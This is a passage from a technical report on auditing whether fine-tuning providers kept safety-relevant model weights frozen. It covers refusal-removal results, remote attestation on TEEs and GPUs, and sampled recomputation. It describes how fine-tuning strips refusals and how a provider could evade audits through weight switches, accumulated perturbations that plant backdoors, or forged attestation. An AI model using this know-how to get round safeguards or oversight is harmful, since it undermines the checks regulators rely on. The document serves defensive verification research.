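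Refusal rates somewhat overstate the damage. Across the six models in Lee and colleagues' main test, 30 percent of answers with the freeze and 7 percent without it contained no refusal but were judged safe by Llama Guard. Many of these answers called the request illegal or unethical and gave no help.

### Customers with no wish to break the model

Harmless training data can also weaken refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Updates for an unrelated task may start at right angles to the directions in weight space that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training objective then bends them towards those directions.

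In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on an ordinary task, then tested it with direct harmful requests and three jailbreak techniques. With no weights frozen, 53.84 percent of the attacks succeeded on average. Freezing the 10 percent of weights most relevant to safety reduced this to 33.95 percent, and freezing half of the weights reduced it to 18.43 percent.

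The paper's own method reduced the figure to 14.67 percent while freezing only a tenth of the entries. It multiplies each weight matrix W by a rotation matrix U, chosen to concentrate safety-relevant information in fewer entries, and freezes some entries of WU rather than of W itself. In a second test, on Llama 2 7B Chat, the advantage over freezing ordinary weights was smaller (6.90 against 9.17 percent), and the model did slightly worse at maths.

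For this method, the provider would have to commit to WU instead of W, which was used in the previous section, and put the frozen entries in leaves of their own. Training the unfrozen entries of WU changes weights throughout W, so an auditor comparing hashes of W would find a mismatch even if the provider had followed the policy.

Freezing the wrong weights may make a model less safe than freezing none. Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, which freezes individual "safety neurons". All four models in their main comparison, and two tested separately, ended up less safe than after full fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B, 54.35 percent of attacks succeeded after SN-Tune, compared with 9.28 percent after full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues set the learning rate separately for each method, so the freeze may not be the only cause.

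Freezing the original weights and training an adapter does not guarantee a safer model than full fine-tuning. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) studied models that process both images and text, and found that those tuned with adapters were less safe than fully fine-tuned ones when some of the training data was harmful. The difference largely disappeared once the researchers removed the harmful data. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) argues that adapters are safer because they leave the original weights alone, and calls them mandatory for regulated industries. But its evidence is a fully fine-tuned model's score of zero on a maths benchmark, which does not measure refusals.

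The content of the training data may affect a model's behaviour more than how the training software updates the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models trained on their own answers became much less harmful than models trained on human answers to the same questions, even though both sets of answers were benign. Under a policy that restricts which weights change, the customer still chooses the training data.

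### What freezing does protect

Freezing guarantees that anything that depends only on the frozen weights will stay the same for a given input, apart from rounding differences between machines. The monitoring tool mentioned earlier, for example, uses the output of block 24 to flag harmful text. After ordinary fine-tuning, a similar probe built by Lee and colleagues could still rank prompts, but its scores had shifted so far that the original cut-off was right at most 60 percent of the time in 49 of 72 measurements (guessing would be right 50 percent of the time). If the provider freezes every block below the monitor, its scores for a given text can't shift beyond those rounding differences. The provider can then test the monitor once and use it with every tuned model.

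Freezing the weights that a monitor relies on can guarantee part of the service's behaviour. If the service blocks every request that the monitor flags, it will keep blocking the same requests after fine-tuning. The guarantee holds only if the provider keeps the monitor running and serves the audited model. It doesn't cover harmful requests that the monitor missed from the start, or harmless-looking requests that the model's upper blocks have learned to answer harmfully.

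A freeze also narrows the search for the cause when something goes wrong. If a tuned model in the running example behaves differently from the base model on the same text, and the software around them is the same, the cause must be in the top 8 blocks.

Finally, a breach of the policy is easy to establish. Once the auditor has ruled out the file-format problems described earlier, a mismatch in a frozen block means someone changed it. The results of behavioural tests are easier to dispute. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers both by searching for refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard, and the two methods disagreed on more than a tenth of them.

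### Policies that make the proof informative

A proof of freezing is most useful when the policy names a property that the frozen weights fully determine, such as the monitor's scores. It is least useful when the policy promises that customers cannot remove refusals but allows adapters on every layer, because the proof would then hold even for a model like the one Lermen and colleagues produced.

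If the regulator is mainly worried about accidents, the policy could combine the freeze with a limit on harmful training data. The provider would need to measure how much harmful data its own model tolerates under the freeze. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting both the range where a freeze helps and the point where it fails. This approach would also need evidence about the data the job used, which comes under the declared-run claim.

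Where customers may be malicious, someone has to test the finished model's behaviour. The auditor should hash the weights it tests, to tie the results to a particular model. The tests also need enough prompts. If a model refuses all 100 harmful prompts in a random sample, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be around 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even a much larger sample could miss a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The auditor should also include harmless prompts, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test of only harmful ones. Lee and colleagues found that one repair method restored refusals to 98 percent but also made the model refuse 66 percent of benign prompts.

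Testing every customer's model this thoroughly would be expensive, but a freezing proof could reduce the work. Before offering the service, the provider could ask experts to try to remove the model's refusals by training only the top 8 blocks on any data they choose. If they succeed, as Lee and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B, the regulator knows that the freeze does not protect refusals. If a serious effort fails, as it might with a model like OLMo 2 13B and a single trainable layer, that failure is evidence about every model customers could produce under the same freeze. A proof for each job would then show that the customer's model is one of them. The experts should also try training all 32 blocks and restoring the lower 24 afterwards, unless the provider can prove that its jobs keep those blocks frozen throughout.

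## Remote attestation of the training environment

To prove that a job kept the lower 24 blocks frozen throughout training, the provider needs evidence about the training program, and remote attestation is the most direct way to get it. The job runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's operator, and the hardware signs a report of the software it loaded there. An auditor who has read that software knows what the job could have done to the frozen blocks. The evidence covers every training step without revealing the weights or the customer's data to the auditor.

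### How a processor reports what it loaded

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), which starts everything else. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. Software can't write a value of its own choosing to this register. It can only extend it by the rule

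new value = H( old value ‖ H(next component) )

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and on their order. If the provider loads an altered kernel, no later step can bring the register back to the value that the original kernel would have produced, because nobody knows how to find an input that hashes to a chosen result.

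Secure boot is a related safeguard in which each stage runs the next one only if it has a valid signature. This keeps out unsigned software, but it doesn't record which signed version ran, which an auditor needs to know.

Intel's SGX isolates a single program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. VMs suit training software better because it can run in them almost unchanged. In both cases the processor hashes the initial contents of the protected memory and holds a signing key certified by its manufacturer.

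1. The auditor sends the VM a nonce, which is a random number used once.
2. Software in the VM asks the processor for a report and supplies the nonce to go into it.
3. The processor adds the measurement, its firmware version and whether debugging is switched on, then signs the result.
4. The auditor checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked them.
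5. The auditor checks the nonce. If it matches, the report is a fresh one and not a copy saved from an earlier, honest start-up.
6. The auditor compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the hash that the approved software should produce.

The attestation report has a small field that the software fills in. The nonce goes there, and the software can add hashes that let an auditor link a training result to the code that produced it.

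### Adding a GPU

A CPU's attestation report does not cover the GPU, where nearly all the training happens. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that early confidential computing systems protected only the CPU and its memory, and that NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, describes the start-up sequence. NVIDIA fuses a key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the VM exchanges keys with that firmware, and the two then encrypt their communication. The VM requests a signed report from the GPU, and computations can start only after the report passes its check.

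NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that NVIDIA runs the check through an online service, which compares the evidence from the GPU and the processor with manifests of known-good measurements. Intel offers a combined service that verifies the processor's evidence, passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns one signed token containing both results.

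The auditor needs reports from both the GPU and the processor. The GPU's measurements describe its firmware and configuration, but only the processor's measurement can reflect the training script, which is part of the VM. A GPU report alone could also come from a genuine GPU in another machine. To prevent this, the approved software in the VM should check the GPU's report over the encrypted channel between the VM and the GPU, and refuse to train if the check fails. The auditor can then use the processor's measurement to confirm that the VM contained this safeguard.

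The channel also protects the weights as they move. On most current systems, the processor and GPU exchange data through bounce buffers, which are areas of ordinary memory that the machine's operator can read. The data in them is encrypted and carries an authentication tag, so decryption fails if anyone alters it. Both ends also count messages, so the operator can't resend an old one. Swapping a frozen block on its way to the GPU would therefore cause an error.

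### One attested job, step by step

A job in the running example could go like this.

1. The provider writes a policy file. It contains the root hash of the base model, the list of frozen parts (blocks 1 to 24 and the embeddings), a ban on adapters in those parts, the storage format to use for hashing, and the permitted range of each customer setting.
2. The provider builds a VM image with the policy file, the training script and all the software they need. The auditor reads the source code, builds the same image independently and notes the measurement it should produce.
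3. The provider starts the VM, and the hardware measures the image, including the policy file.
4. The VM generates a pair of signing keys and obtains a report containing the auditor's nonce and a hash of the public key. The auditor checks this report. The private key never leaves the VM, so anything signed with it must have come from the approved software.
5. The script loads the base weights, hashes each block and stops if the root differs from the one in the policy file.
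6. It loads the customer's training file and settings, hashes them and rejects any setting outside the permitted range.
7. It trains blocks 25 to 32.
8. It hashes all 32 blocks and the embeddings again. If any frozen part has changed, it stops without signing anything.
9. It signs a manifest that names the policy, data, settings, base model and result by their hashes.

The auditor checks the manifest's signature against the key from step 4, and the base model's root against the commitment the provider published earlier. If both checks pass, the provider has evidence for two of the four claims: unchanged weights and the declared run. A provider that trained all 32 blocks and restored the lower 24 at the end would need a different script, which would have a different measurement. The auditor cannot tell from the manifest whether the provider also used a second, unreported VM.

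Steps 7 and 8 should use separate code. If a bug left block 12 trainable, training would change it and the second round of hashing would detect the change. The auditor can therefore confirm the unchanged-weights claim by reviewing the short program that loads and hashes files. To confirm the declared-run claim, the auditor must also review the training code.

The script must hash each file while reading it into protected memory. The operator controls the disks, so if the script hashed a file and then reopened it for training, the operator could swap the file in between.

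Microsoft's cheapest tier can pause a job and resume it later, which requires saving a checkpoint outside the TEE. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the keys protecting the VM and the GPU disappear when the VM closes or the GPU resets, so the resumed job needs a new attestation. It also has to verify that it is starting from the right checkpoint. Otherwise, the provider could train the upper blocks elsewhere alongside altered lower blocks, then substitute a checkpoint that combines those upper blocks with lower 24 blocks that still match the base model. The first VM can prevent this by signing a hash of the checkpoint, including the optimizer state, before it closes.

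If the provider rents its machines, it can encrypt the base weights and release the decryption key only after the check in step 4. It could use the same method to release encrypted weights to a customer's machine.

### What researchers have built

Researchers have built much of this procedure to prove other things about training. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) designed *LAMINATOR* to make model cards verifiable. These are short documents in which companies describe how they trained and tested a model, and readers normally have to take them on trust. In LAMINATOR, a Python script inside an SGX enclave trains or tests the model and puts a hash of its output into the signed report. The measurement covers the script and the machine-learning library. For training, the signed statement names the finished model, its architecture, the training settings and the data.

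Laminator's models were trained from scratch, so proving that parameters stayed frozen during fine-tuning would require one more hash, that of the base model. Duddu and colleagues designed the system so that adding a new property requires changing only the measuring script.

Laminator can also attest to properties of the training data, such as the ratio of men to women. This could help a provider whose freeze protects refusals only when a small share of the data is harmful, as Lee and colleagues found. The script could run a classifier over the customer's file and sign the share of examples it flagged. The auditor would still have to judge how many harmful examples the classifier misses.

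In Laminator, producing a signed statement about training added at most 0.32 percent to the running time. The baseline was the same training already inside a TEE, on a CPU without a GPU, so the figure leaves out the main slowdown, which comes from training under those conditions. The largest text model had under two million parameters, and five passes through 37,500 film reviews took about two and a half days. Hashing would still add little time at the running example's size.

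Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *VERIFIABLEFL* that a start-up report describes the software before it has done any work. It usually doesn't cover the training data, which may arrive later, and it can't be tied to the finished model without further evidence. Their system is for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each stage, such as cleaning data, training locally or combining the results, produces a signed record containing hashes of its input, code and output. An auditor links the records into a graph by matching the output of one stage to the input of the next. The same kind of record would suit a fine-tuning job that is interrupted, or one in which a customer continues training a model from an earlier job.

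Guo and colleagues also object that ordinary attestation depends on secrecy. Some TEEs keep the signing key in protected memory, and anyone who extracts it can forge reports. They propose an "exclave", an environment that guarantees only that nobody has tampered with the computation. Software never has access to the signing key, so an operator could read everything in the exclave and still be unable to forge a record. An exclave suits a provider that trains on its own machines, because the provider has no need to hide the weights from itself. However, the full design requires changes to the chip makers' proprietary firmware. The prototype runs on existing AMD processors, and its designers say its guarantees are slightly weaker.

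### Older GPUs with a trusted processor

Many GPUs in use have no TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) combines such GPUs with a processor that has one. It aims to prove that a company used differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. In training, this means clipping each example's gradient to a maximum size and adding random noise. A company may be tempted to skip the noise because it makes the model less accurate.

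In this system, an untrusted GPU computes and clips the gradients. The CPU's TEE holds the model and optimizer state, adds the noise and applies the updates. It also checks the GPU by recomputing a random sample of its work. Training this way takes 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than private training of language models on ordinary GPUs. Training entirely in the CPU's TEE is about eight to nine times slower than on GPUs.

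This division of work would help enforce a freeze. Because the TEE applies every update, it can leave the lower 24 blocks unchanged in its own copy of the model, even if the GPU returns forged gradients.

The declared-run claim would be harder to support, because the GPU could calculate gradients for the top 8 blocks using a second model with altered lower blocks, and the TEE would apply them. Ge and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which the company trains a non-private model outside the TEE and sends gradients that pull the trusted model towards it. Only the random checks can expose this, so the system shares a weakness with other methods that check part of a job, including Jin and colleagues' method.

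In their tests of three such attacks, forging fewer than 50 steps gave the company little or no benefit. They warn that other attacks might do better. The result depends partly on clipping, which limits the effect of each forged step. Ordinary fine-tuning does not clip each example's gradient, so a provider using this design to prove that parameters stayed frozen would have to set its own limit and repeat the tests.

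### How many GPUs one report can cover

Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy published in April, that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work spread across several GPUs. He takes this claim from an earlier paper, but NVIDIA's documents show it is out of date. The table combines information from NVIDIA's white paper, blog post, list of supported platforms and *Release Notes* for its reference design for confidential workloads.

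| GPU and mode | GPUs in one protected VM | Encryption between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, standard mode | 1 | Not needed |
| H100, H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | No |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 1 | Not needed |
| B200 | Up to 8 | Yes |
| B300 | Up to 8 | Yes |

In Protected PCIe mode, the eight GPUs share a VM with the four switches that connect them, and NVIDIA says that attestation measures the switches too. Traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, which matters if the auditor does not trust the people with physical access to the machine. The newer Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and B300, encrypt this traffic in hardware. The reference design requires a multi-GPU job to have every GPU in the machine, so a provider cannot split them between an attested job and another customer.

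A chip's software may not yet support everything the hardware can do, so an auditor should look up the exact software version and not rely on a description of the chip. The August 2025 white paper describes B200 jobs on up to eight GPUs, but NVIDIA's software release notes from the same month list the B200 for single-GPU use only. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user later reports running eight B200s with full encryption after a driver update. Version 1.1.0 of the reference design added the B300.

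The running example needs fewer than eight GPUs. The model's 8 billion weights take up 16 GB. In a common set-up, each of the 2 billion trainable weights needs a 2-byte gradient and three 4-byte numbers for the optimizer, which adds 28 GB. The total of 44 GB leaves 36 GB free on an 80 GB H100 for the intermediate results of training. Training all 8 billion weights would take 128 GB even without intermediate results, which is more than one H100 holds, so freezing weights makes the job easier to attest as well as cheaper.

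Ansari's wider point holds for training runs on hundreds or thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. Fine-tuning a very large model might need that, but most customer jobs should fit on one eight-GPU machine.

### What it costs in speed

The published overheads have different baselines, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Source | Work | Overhead | Baseline |
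|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Training small models on a processor | At most 0.32% more time | Same training, already in a TEE |
| Guo and colleagues | Federated training | Under 12% lower throughput | Training without exclaves |
| Ge and colleagues | Private training of language models | 4.4–14.9% | Same training on GPUs, unverified |
| NVIDIA | Answering requests on B300 GPUs | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput | Confidential mode off |

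NVIDIA claims 98 percent of normal performance in its headline, but eight of its 14 throughput measurements were below 97 percent. The baseline also ran without an optional setting that can speed up communication between GPUs, so the gap to the fastest unprotected system may be wider. Most importantly, NVIDIA measured a model answering requests rather than one being trained.

Ge and colleagues say that encrypted bounce buffers slow training substantially on the H100 and H200. How much they would slow the running example depends on how often data crosses between processor and GPU. If everything fits on one GPU, the weights cross once in each direction, and the 100 million tokens, at four bytes each, add only 400 MB over the whole job. NVIDIA also identifies a delay each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work, which matters less when the pieces are large. Training on big batches should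 therefore slow down less than answering short requests. A provider could measure the slowdown on its own service by running the same job with confidential mode on and off.

### What the auditor has to trust

A valid signature shows that someone used a key certified by the manufacturer. If Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, by mistake or under government pressure, certified a key that was not inside a genuine chip, its holder could sign false reports. With a false processor report from an Intel or AMD key, the provider could claim to have run any software. With a false GPU report from an NVIDIA key, it could attach a device that returned wrong results, including wrong hashes. The script should therefore copy the finished weights back to the processor and hash them there, even though GPUs hash faster.

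The auditor may also rely on the manufacturers' online services. NVIDIA provides tools for checking a GPU's attestation report locally, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the online service's answer, but the reference measurements still come from NVIDIA.

Firmware versions matter because a chip with a known flaw still produces valid signatures. The auditor needs a minimum version for each component and has to raise it when the manufacturer fixes a flaw. The list of components can be long. The first release of NVIDIA's reference design names specific versions of the host operating system, the VM software and several tools for managing GPUs. Some flaws can't be fixed with an update. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the hardware has to be replaced.

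The reference measurement is a hash, so the auditor can't tell from it what the software does. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code produces exactly the same file each time, the auditor can build the source it reviewed and check that the hashes match. Ordinary builds often produce different files because they insert the date or download the latest version of a library. Without a reproducible build, the auditor has to trust the provider's claim that the VM runs the reviewed code. Some components are hard to review in any case. For example, NVIDIA distributes several of its mathematical libraries only in compiled form, so the auditor can confirm which version ran but can't read its source.

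Attestation also doesn't show that the approved code is correct. Duddu and colleagues note that a signed report can confirm that a company used a particular program for differential privacy, but not that the program gives the promised privacy. In a freezing job, a faulty hashing routine could read the original base file twice and never read the finished model. The auditor can test for this by running the image on a small model, changing one frozen weight just before step 8, and checking that the script doesn't produce a signature.

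### Settings that the measurement leaves out

A measurement is useful only if it covers everything that can change how the job behaves. Laminator runs ordinary programs in SGX using a tool, Gramine, that includes the hashes of "trusted files" in the measurement but lets the program open "allowed files" without any check. If the provider listed the policy file as an allowed file, it could then edit the file to unfreeze all 32 blocks without changing the measurement.

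Similar gaps can arise in a VM. The operator might pass start-up options that the measurement doesn't include, or the training library might load extensions from an unmeasured folder. A remote login would let an administrator change the script after the hardware had measured it. Some older formats for storing weights can also contain code that runs when a program loads them, so the image should accept only formats that hold nothing but numbers and labels, such as safetensors.

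The hardware's mode also matters. Debugging mode may let the operator inspect or change a VM, so the auditor must reject any attestation report with debugging on. NVIDIA's GPUs have a separate developer mode that keeps the encryption but allows access to performance counters, which record how hard the chip is working. Normal confidential mode disables these counters because they could reveal what a customer is computing, but this also removes one possible source of data for compute metering.

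The start-up measurement can't include settings that arrive later, so the approved script has to check them against the policy and list them in the manifest, as in step 6. To look for gaps, the auditor can change the settings one at a time in a test copy and confirm that each change alters the measurement, appears in the manifest or stops the job. If a change affects the result but does none of these, the evidence doesn't cover that setting.

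### When the provider owns the machines

Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly for customers who choose the software but don't trust the cloud company that runs it. When a regulator audits a company that trains its own model in its own data centre, the same company writes the software, runs the machines and stands to gain from a false report. It can also work on a machine for months without anyone watching.

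Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's design addresses "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks." Researchers have demonstrated both physical attacks on TEEs and weaknesses in attestation protocols. A signing key taken from a single chip might let the provider sign manifests for jobs that ran on unprotected machines. The auditor can reduce this risk by keeping a register of approved chips and their locations and rejecting reports from any others, but this doesn't help if the compromised chip is on the register.

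How serious this is depends on whom the auditor suspects. Attestation is strong evidence that the frozen parameters weren't changed by a bug in the training code or by an employee who can submit jobs but can't touch the hardware. It also works well when the provider rents machines from a separate cloud company, because the provider would need that company's help to fake a report by physical means. If the provider has its own data centres, as Google and AWS do, a regulator could ask it to run the audited jobs on machines that someone else controls. The provider would then depend on the TEE to keep its weights secret, which TEEs were designed to do.

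If the jobs have to stay in the provider's building, the regulator could make tampering easier to detect. Ansari argues that governments should aim for this instead of hardware that nobody can break into, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards at nuclear sites. For attested training, that might mean sealed server cases, cameras and unannounced visits. He thinks the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a government with physical access is substantial but narrowing.

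The regulator can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's key. Someone with a stolen key can put a valid signature on a false manifest, but repeating part of the training on other hardware could reveal that the declared data and settings don't produce the declared weights.

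## Re-running parts of the job and proving it cryptographically

Attestation requires the auditor to trust a chip that the provider may control. The auditor can also check the training itself, either by having parts of it repeated or by asking for a mathematical proof that the provider did it correctly. Both methods give evidence for the declared-run claim, and both work when the training runs on GPUs without a TEE.

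### Cutting the job into a grid

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE, a system that records a job as it runs so that a TEE can recompute parts of it later. The training runs on ordinary GPUs, and only the checks need a processor with a TEE. If the running example's job takes 3,200 steps of 31,250 tokens each, AFTUNE would handle it as follows.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the base model. The customer's data is also hashed, by the customer or the auditor.
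2. The provider divides the 32 blocks into 8 groups of 4, and the 3,200 steps into 400 groups of 8. This gives a grid of 3,200 cells, each covering four blocks for eight steps.
3. During training, the GPU hashes the numbers at the edges of each cell. At every step these are the activations that one group of blocks passes up to the next and the gradients that come back down. At the end of every eight steps they are the weights and the optimizer state.
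4. The provider sends the hashes to the auditor and stores the numbers behind them.
5. After the job, the auditor picks some cells. The provider loads the stored numbers for those cells into a TEE.
6. The TEE checks the numbers against the hashes. It then recomputes the eight steps for those four blocks and compares the results with the recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences.
7. The TEE reports whether the cell passed, and the auditor never sees the weights.

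The published pseudocode differs from this in one respect. It hashes the recomputed values and fails the cell if those hashes don't match the recorded ones. Read literally, it would reject honest jobs, because results from a processor and a GPU rarely match to the last bit. The paper's written description separates the hash check from the numerical comparison, as in step 6.

Working on one cell at a time keeps the memory requirement low. Jin and colleagues tested with a 16 GB TEE, which was too small for the language models they trained. Training a small image model entirely inside it took 31 times as long as on a GPU. They consider training a practical language model inside a TEE infeasible, but the running example would fit on one H100 in confidential mode. AFTUNE is more useful for providers with older GPUs, or for jobs too large for one protected machine.

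The provider computes all the hashes, so a match between stored numbers and hashes shows only that nobody changed the numbers later. The evidence that the numbers are right comes from the links between cells. Each cell takes its activations from the cell below, its gradients from the cell above and its starting weights from the cell before it in time. If every cell passes, these links lead back to the committed base model and the customer's data. If the auditor checks only some cells, the links between the others remain untested.

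### How likely a sample is to catch cheating

If a job has N cells, the provider has falsified k of them and the auditor picks m at random, the probability that the auditor misses all the false ones is

(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

Jin and colleagues give an example in which 100 of 1,000 cells are false. An auditor who checks 10 cells has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false cell. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the auditor would have to check 29.

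If only one cell is false, an auditor who checks 10 of the 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 for a 95 percent chance. The value of a small sample therefore depends on how many cells a particular kind of cheating must affect.

A provider might use altered lower blocks for the whole job but record the hashes of the original ones. If it records the activations that the altered blocks produce, the cells covering those blocks fail. If it records the activations that the original blocks would have produced, the cells for the upper blocks fail, because their weight updates don't follow from those activations. The auditor could catch either version by checking one cell from each of the eight groups of blocks, if the alteration is large enough to exceed the rounding allowance.

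A more careful provider could train the top 8 blocks in secret alongside altered lower blocks, and run an honest job for the record. Partway through the honest job, it would replace the weights of the top 8 blocks with the secret ones and continue training. Only the two cells that contain the switch, one for blocks 25 to 28 and one for blocks 29 to 32, would fail a check. Checking 10 of the 3,200 cells at random would find at least one of them about 0.6 percent of the time.

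Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a false cell missed by the sample has already done its damage. They argue that the risk of being caught still deters providers, since one detection ends the client's trust and repeated audits make detection more likely. This argument is more convincing for a provider that cheats in every job than for one that makes a single exception for an important customer.

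The auditor can make the switch harder to hide without recomputing anything. AdamW moves a weight by no more than a small multiple of the learning rate at each step, so a TEE could compare consecutive checkpoints and flag any weight change too large for the number of steps between them. The provider would then have to spread the switch over many steps, which would make more cells false.

Checking every cell would remove the uncertainty, but it is slow. In Jin and colleagues' test with Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 training examples produced about 128 cells, and each took 48 seconds to verify. Checking them all on one TEE would take an hour and 43 minutes, while training on the GPU took 63 seconds. The cells are independent, so a provider with a hundred TEEs could check them in about the same time as the training.

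### Whether hashes prove that training happened

Commitments alone don't prove that a provider trained the model. A provider that did no training could send the auditor random strings of the right length, and the auditor wouldn't notice until someone asked for the numbers behind them. Jin and colleagues are therefore wrong, taken literally, when they suggest that "the existence of commitments already proves that training occurred" in cases where a provider is suspected of skipping epochs or returning the base model untouched.

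Their practical advice to check a few cells at random is sound for this kind of fraud. In their example, the provider does one sixth of the agreed work. If it fills the rest of the grid with random strings, ten random checks would all land on genuine cells about once in 60 million attempts. The evidence is the provider's ability to produce numbers that match the hashes and hold up when recomputed.

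Choosing the cells afterwards helps only if the auditor already has their hashes. Otherwise the provider could do the training for those cells alone.

### What the grid adds to a freeze

The auditor can learn a good deal about frozen blocks without recomputing any cells. AFTUNE's full fine-tuning mode records a hash of every layer's weights at the end of each group of steps. In the running example, each block's hash should stay the same for blocks 1 to 24 at all 401 points, including the start. The comparison is exact, so it needs no rounding allowance or sampling.

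As with the comparison of finished models, the provider could send copies of the original hashes. A TEE can rule this out for the finished weights by hashing them itself. For the rest of the job, the auditor depends on sampled recomputation, which allows for rounding differences.

AFTUNE's LoRA mode gives the auditor less to compare because it skips the repeated hashing of large weight matrices to save time. It stores the base weights once and reloads them for each check. A provider that wanted exact comparisons throughout a LoRA job would have to restore that hashing.

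Freezing the lowest blocks also makes the cells for those blocks easier to check. Training needs gradients only as far down as the lowest trainable weight, so in the running example the backward pass stops at block 25. The cells for blocks 1 to 24 contain only forward passes through weights that never change. A TEE could recompute the output of block 24 for any training example from the text and the base model, without checkpoints. This doesn't work if the embeddings are trainable or the lower blocks have adapters.

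### The cost of recording a job

The table shows the extra training time and the storage that Jin and colleagues measured. Cell size gives the number of layers and the number of steps in each cell.

| Model and method | Cell size | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB |
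| Qwen2.5 14B, full | 2 × 4 | 32% | 315 GB |
| Qwen2.5 14B, full | 4 × 8 | 19% | 214 GB |
| Qwen2.5 14B, full | 4 × 16 | 14% | 165 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 4 × 8 | 16–17% | 115–118 GB |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LoRA | 4 × 8 | 14–15% | 159–160 GB |

Larger cells have fewer edges to hash and store, but each takes longer to verify. Hashing takes most of the extra time, and the GPU has to wait until it finishes.

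These figures come from training with SGD, a simple optimizer that keeps little or no record of earlier gradients. AdamW keeps two extra numbers for every trainable weight, which the system also has to hash and store. With AdamW and cells of 4 × 8, the extra time for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 21 to 33 percent and the storage from 146 to 207 GB.

Storage grows with the number of tokens. If each token's activations consist of 4,096 two-byte numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, recording activations and gradients at all nine edges would take about 15 TB for the running example's 100 million tokens. Leaving out the gradients that the frozen blocks don't need would reduce this to about 9 TB, plus checkpoints.

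The provider doesn't have to keep all of this until the end. It can send the hashes for each completed stage, let the auditor choose cells from that stage, and then delete the rest. Alternatively, it can keep only the hashes and repeat the whole job when the auditor asks for particular cells, which doubles the training cost. Repeating the job works only if the second run produces exactly the same numbers as the first.

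### Why GPUs give slightly different results

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal published in June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain that the order of addition in common GPU software depends on how the hardware schedules these threads. Two runs on the same GPU can therefore differ in their last bits. Different types of GPU also add numbers in different built-in orders and follow different rounding rules. Small differences can grow because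 each training step starts from the results of the one before, and a single different bit is enough to change a hash.

AFTUNE deals with this by accepting small differences between a recomputation and the record. Its cells are short, which limits how far an honest recomputation can drift. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this tolerance by slightly altering the weights to plant a backdoor or make the model answer a chosen input wrongly. The smallest alterations that worked were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors.

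That test used a single disturbance, but a provider could add one in every group of steps. Each cell starts from recorded weights that already include any earlier disturbances, so every cell could stay within the allowance while the disturbances added up. Over the running example's 400 groups of steps, disturbances in the same direction could total 400 times the allowance for one cell. An auditor should test this attack before setting a threshold.

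Exact replication removes the need for an allowance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh achieved it across three types of NVIDIA GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer and the auditor both compute at higher precision than the result requires, then round after each intermediate operation. The hardware differences are usually too small to affect the rounded value, but a value almost halfway between two rounded numbers might round up on one GPU and down on the other. The trainer logs which way it rounded these values, and the auditor follows the log. This gave identical results at 32-bit precision for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million, which is about a seventieth of the size of the running example.

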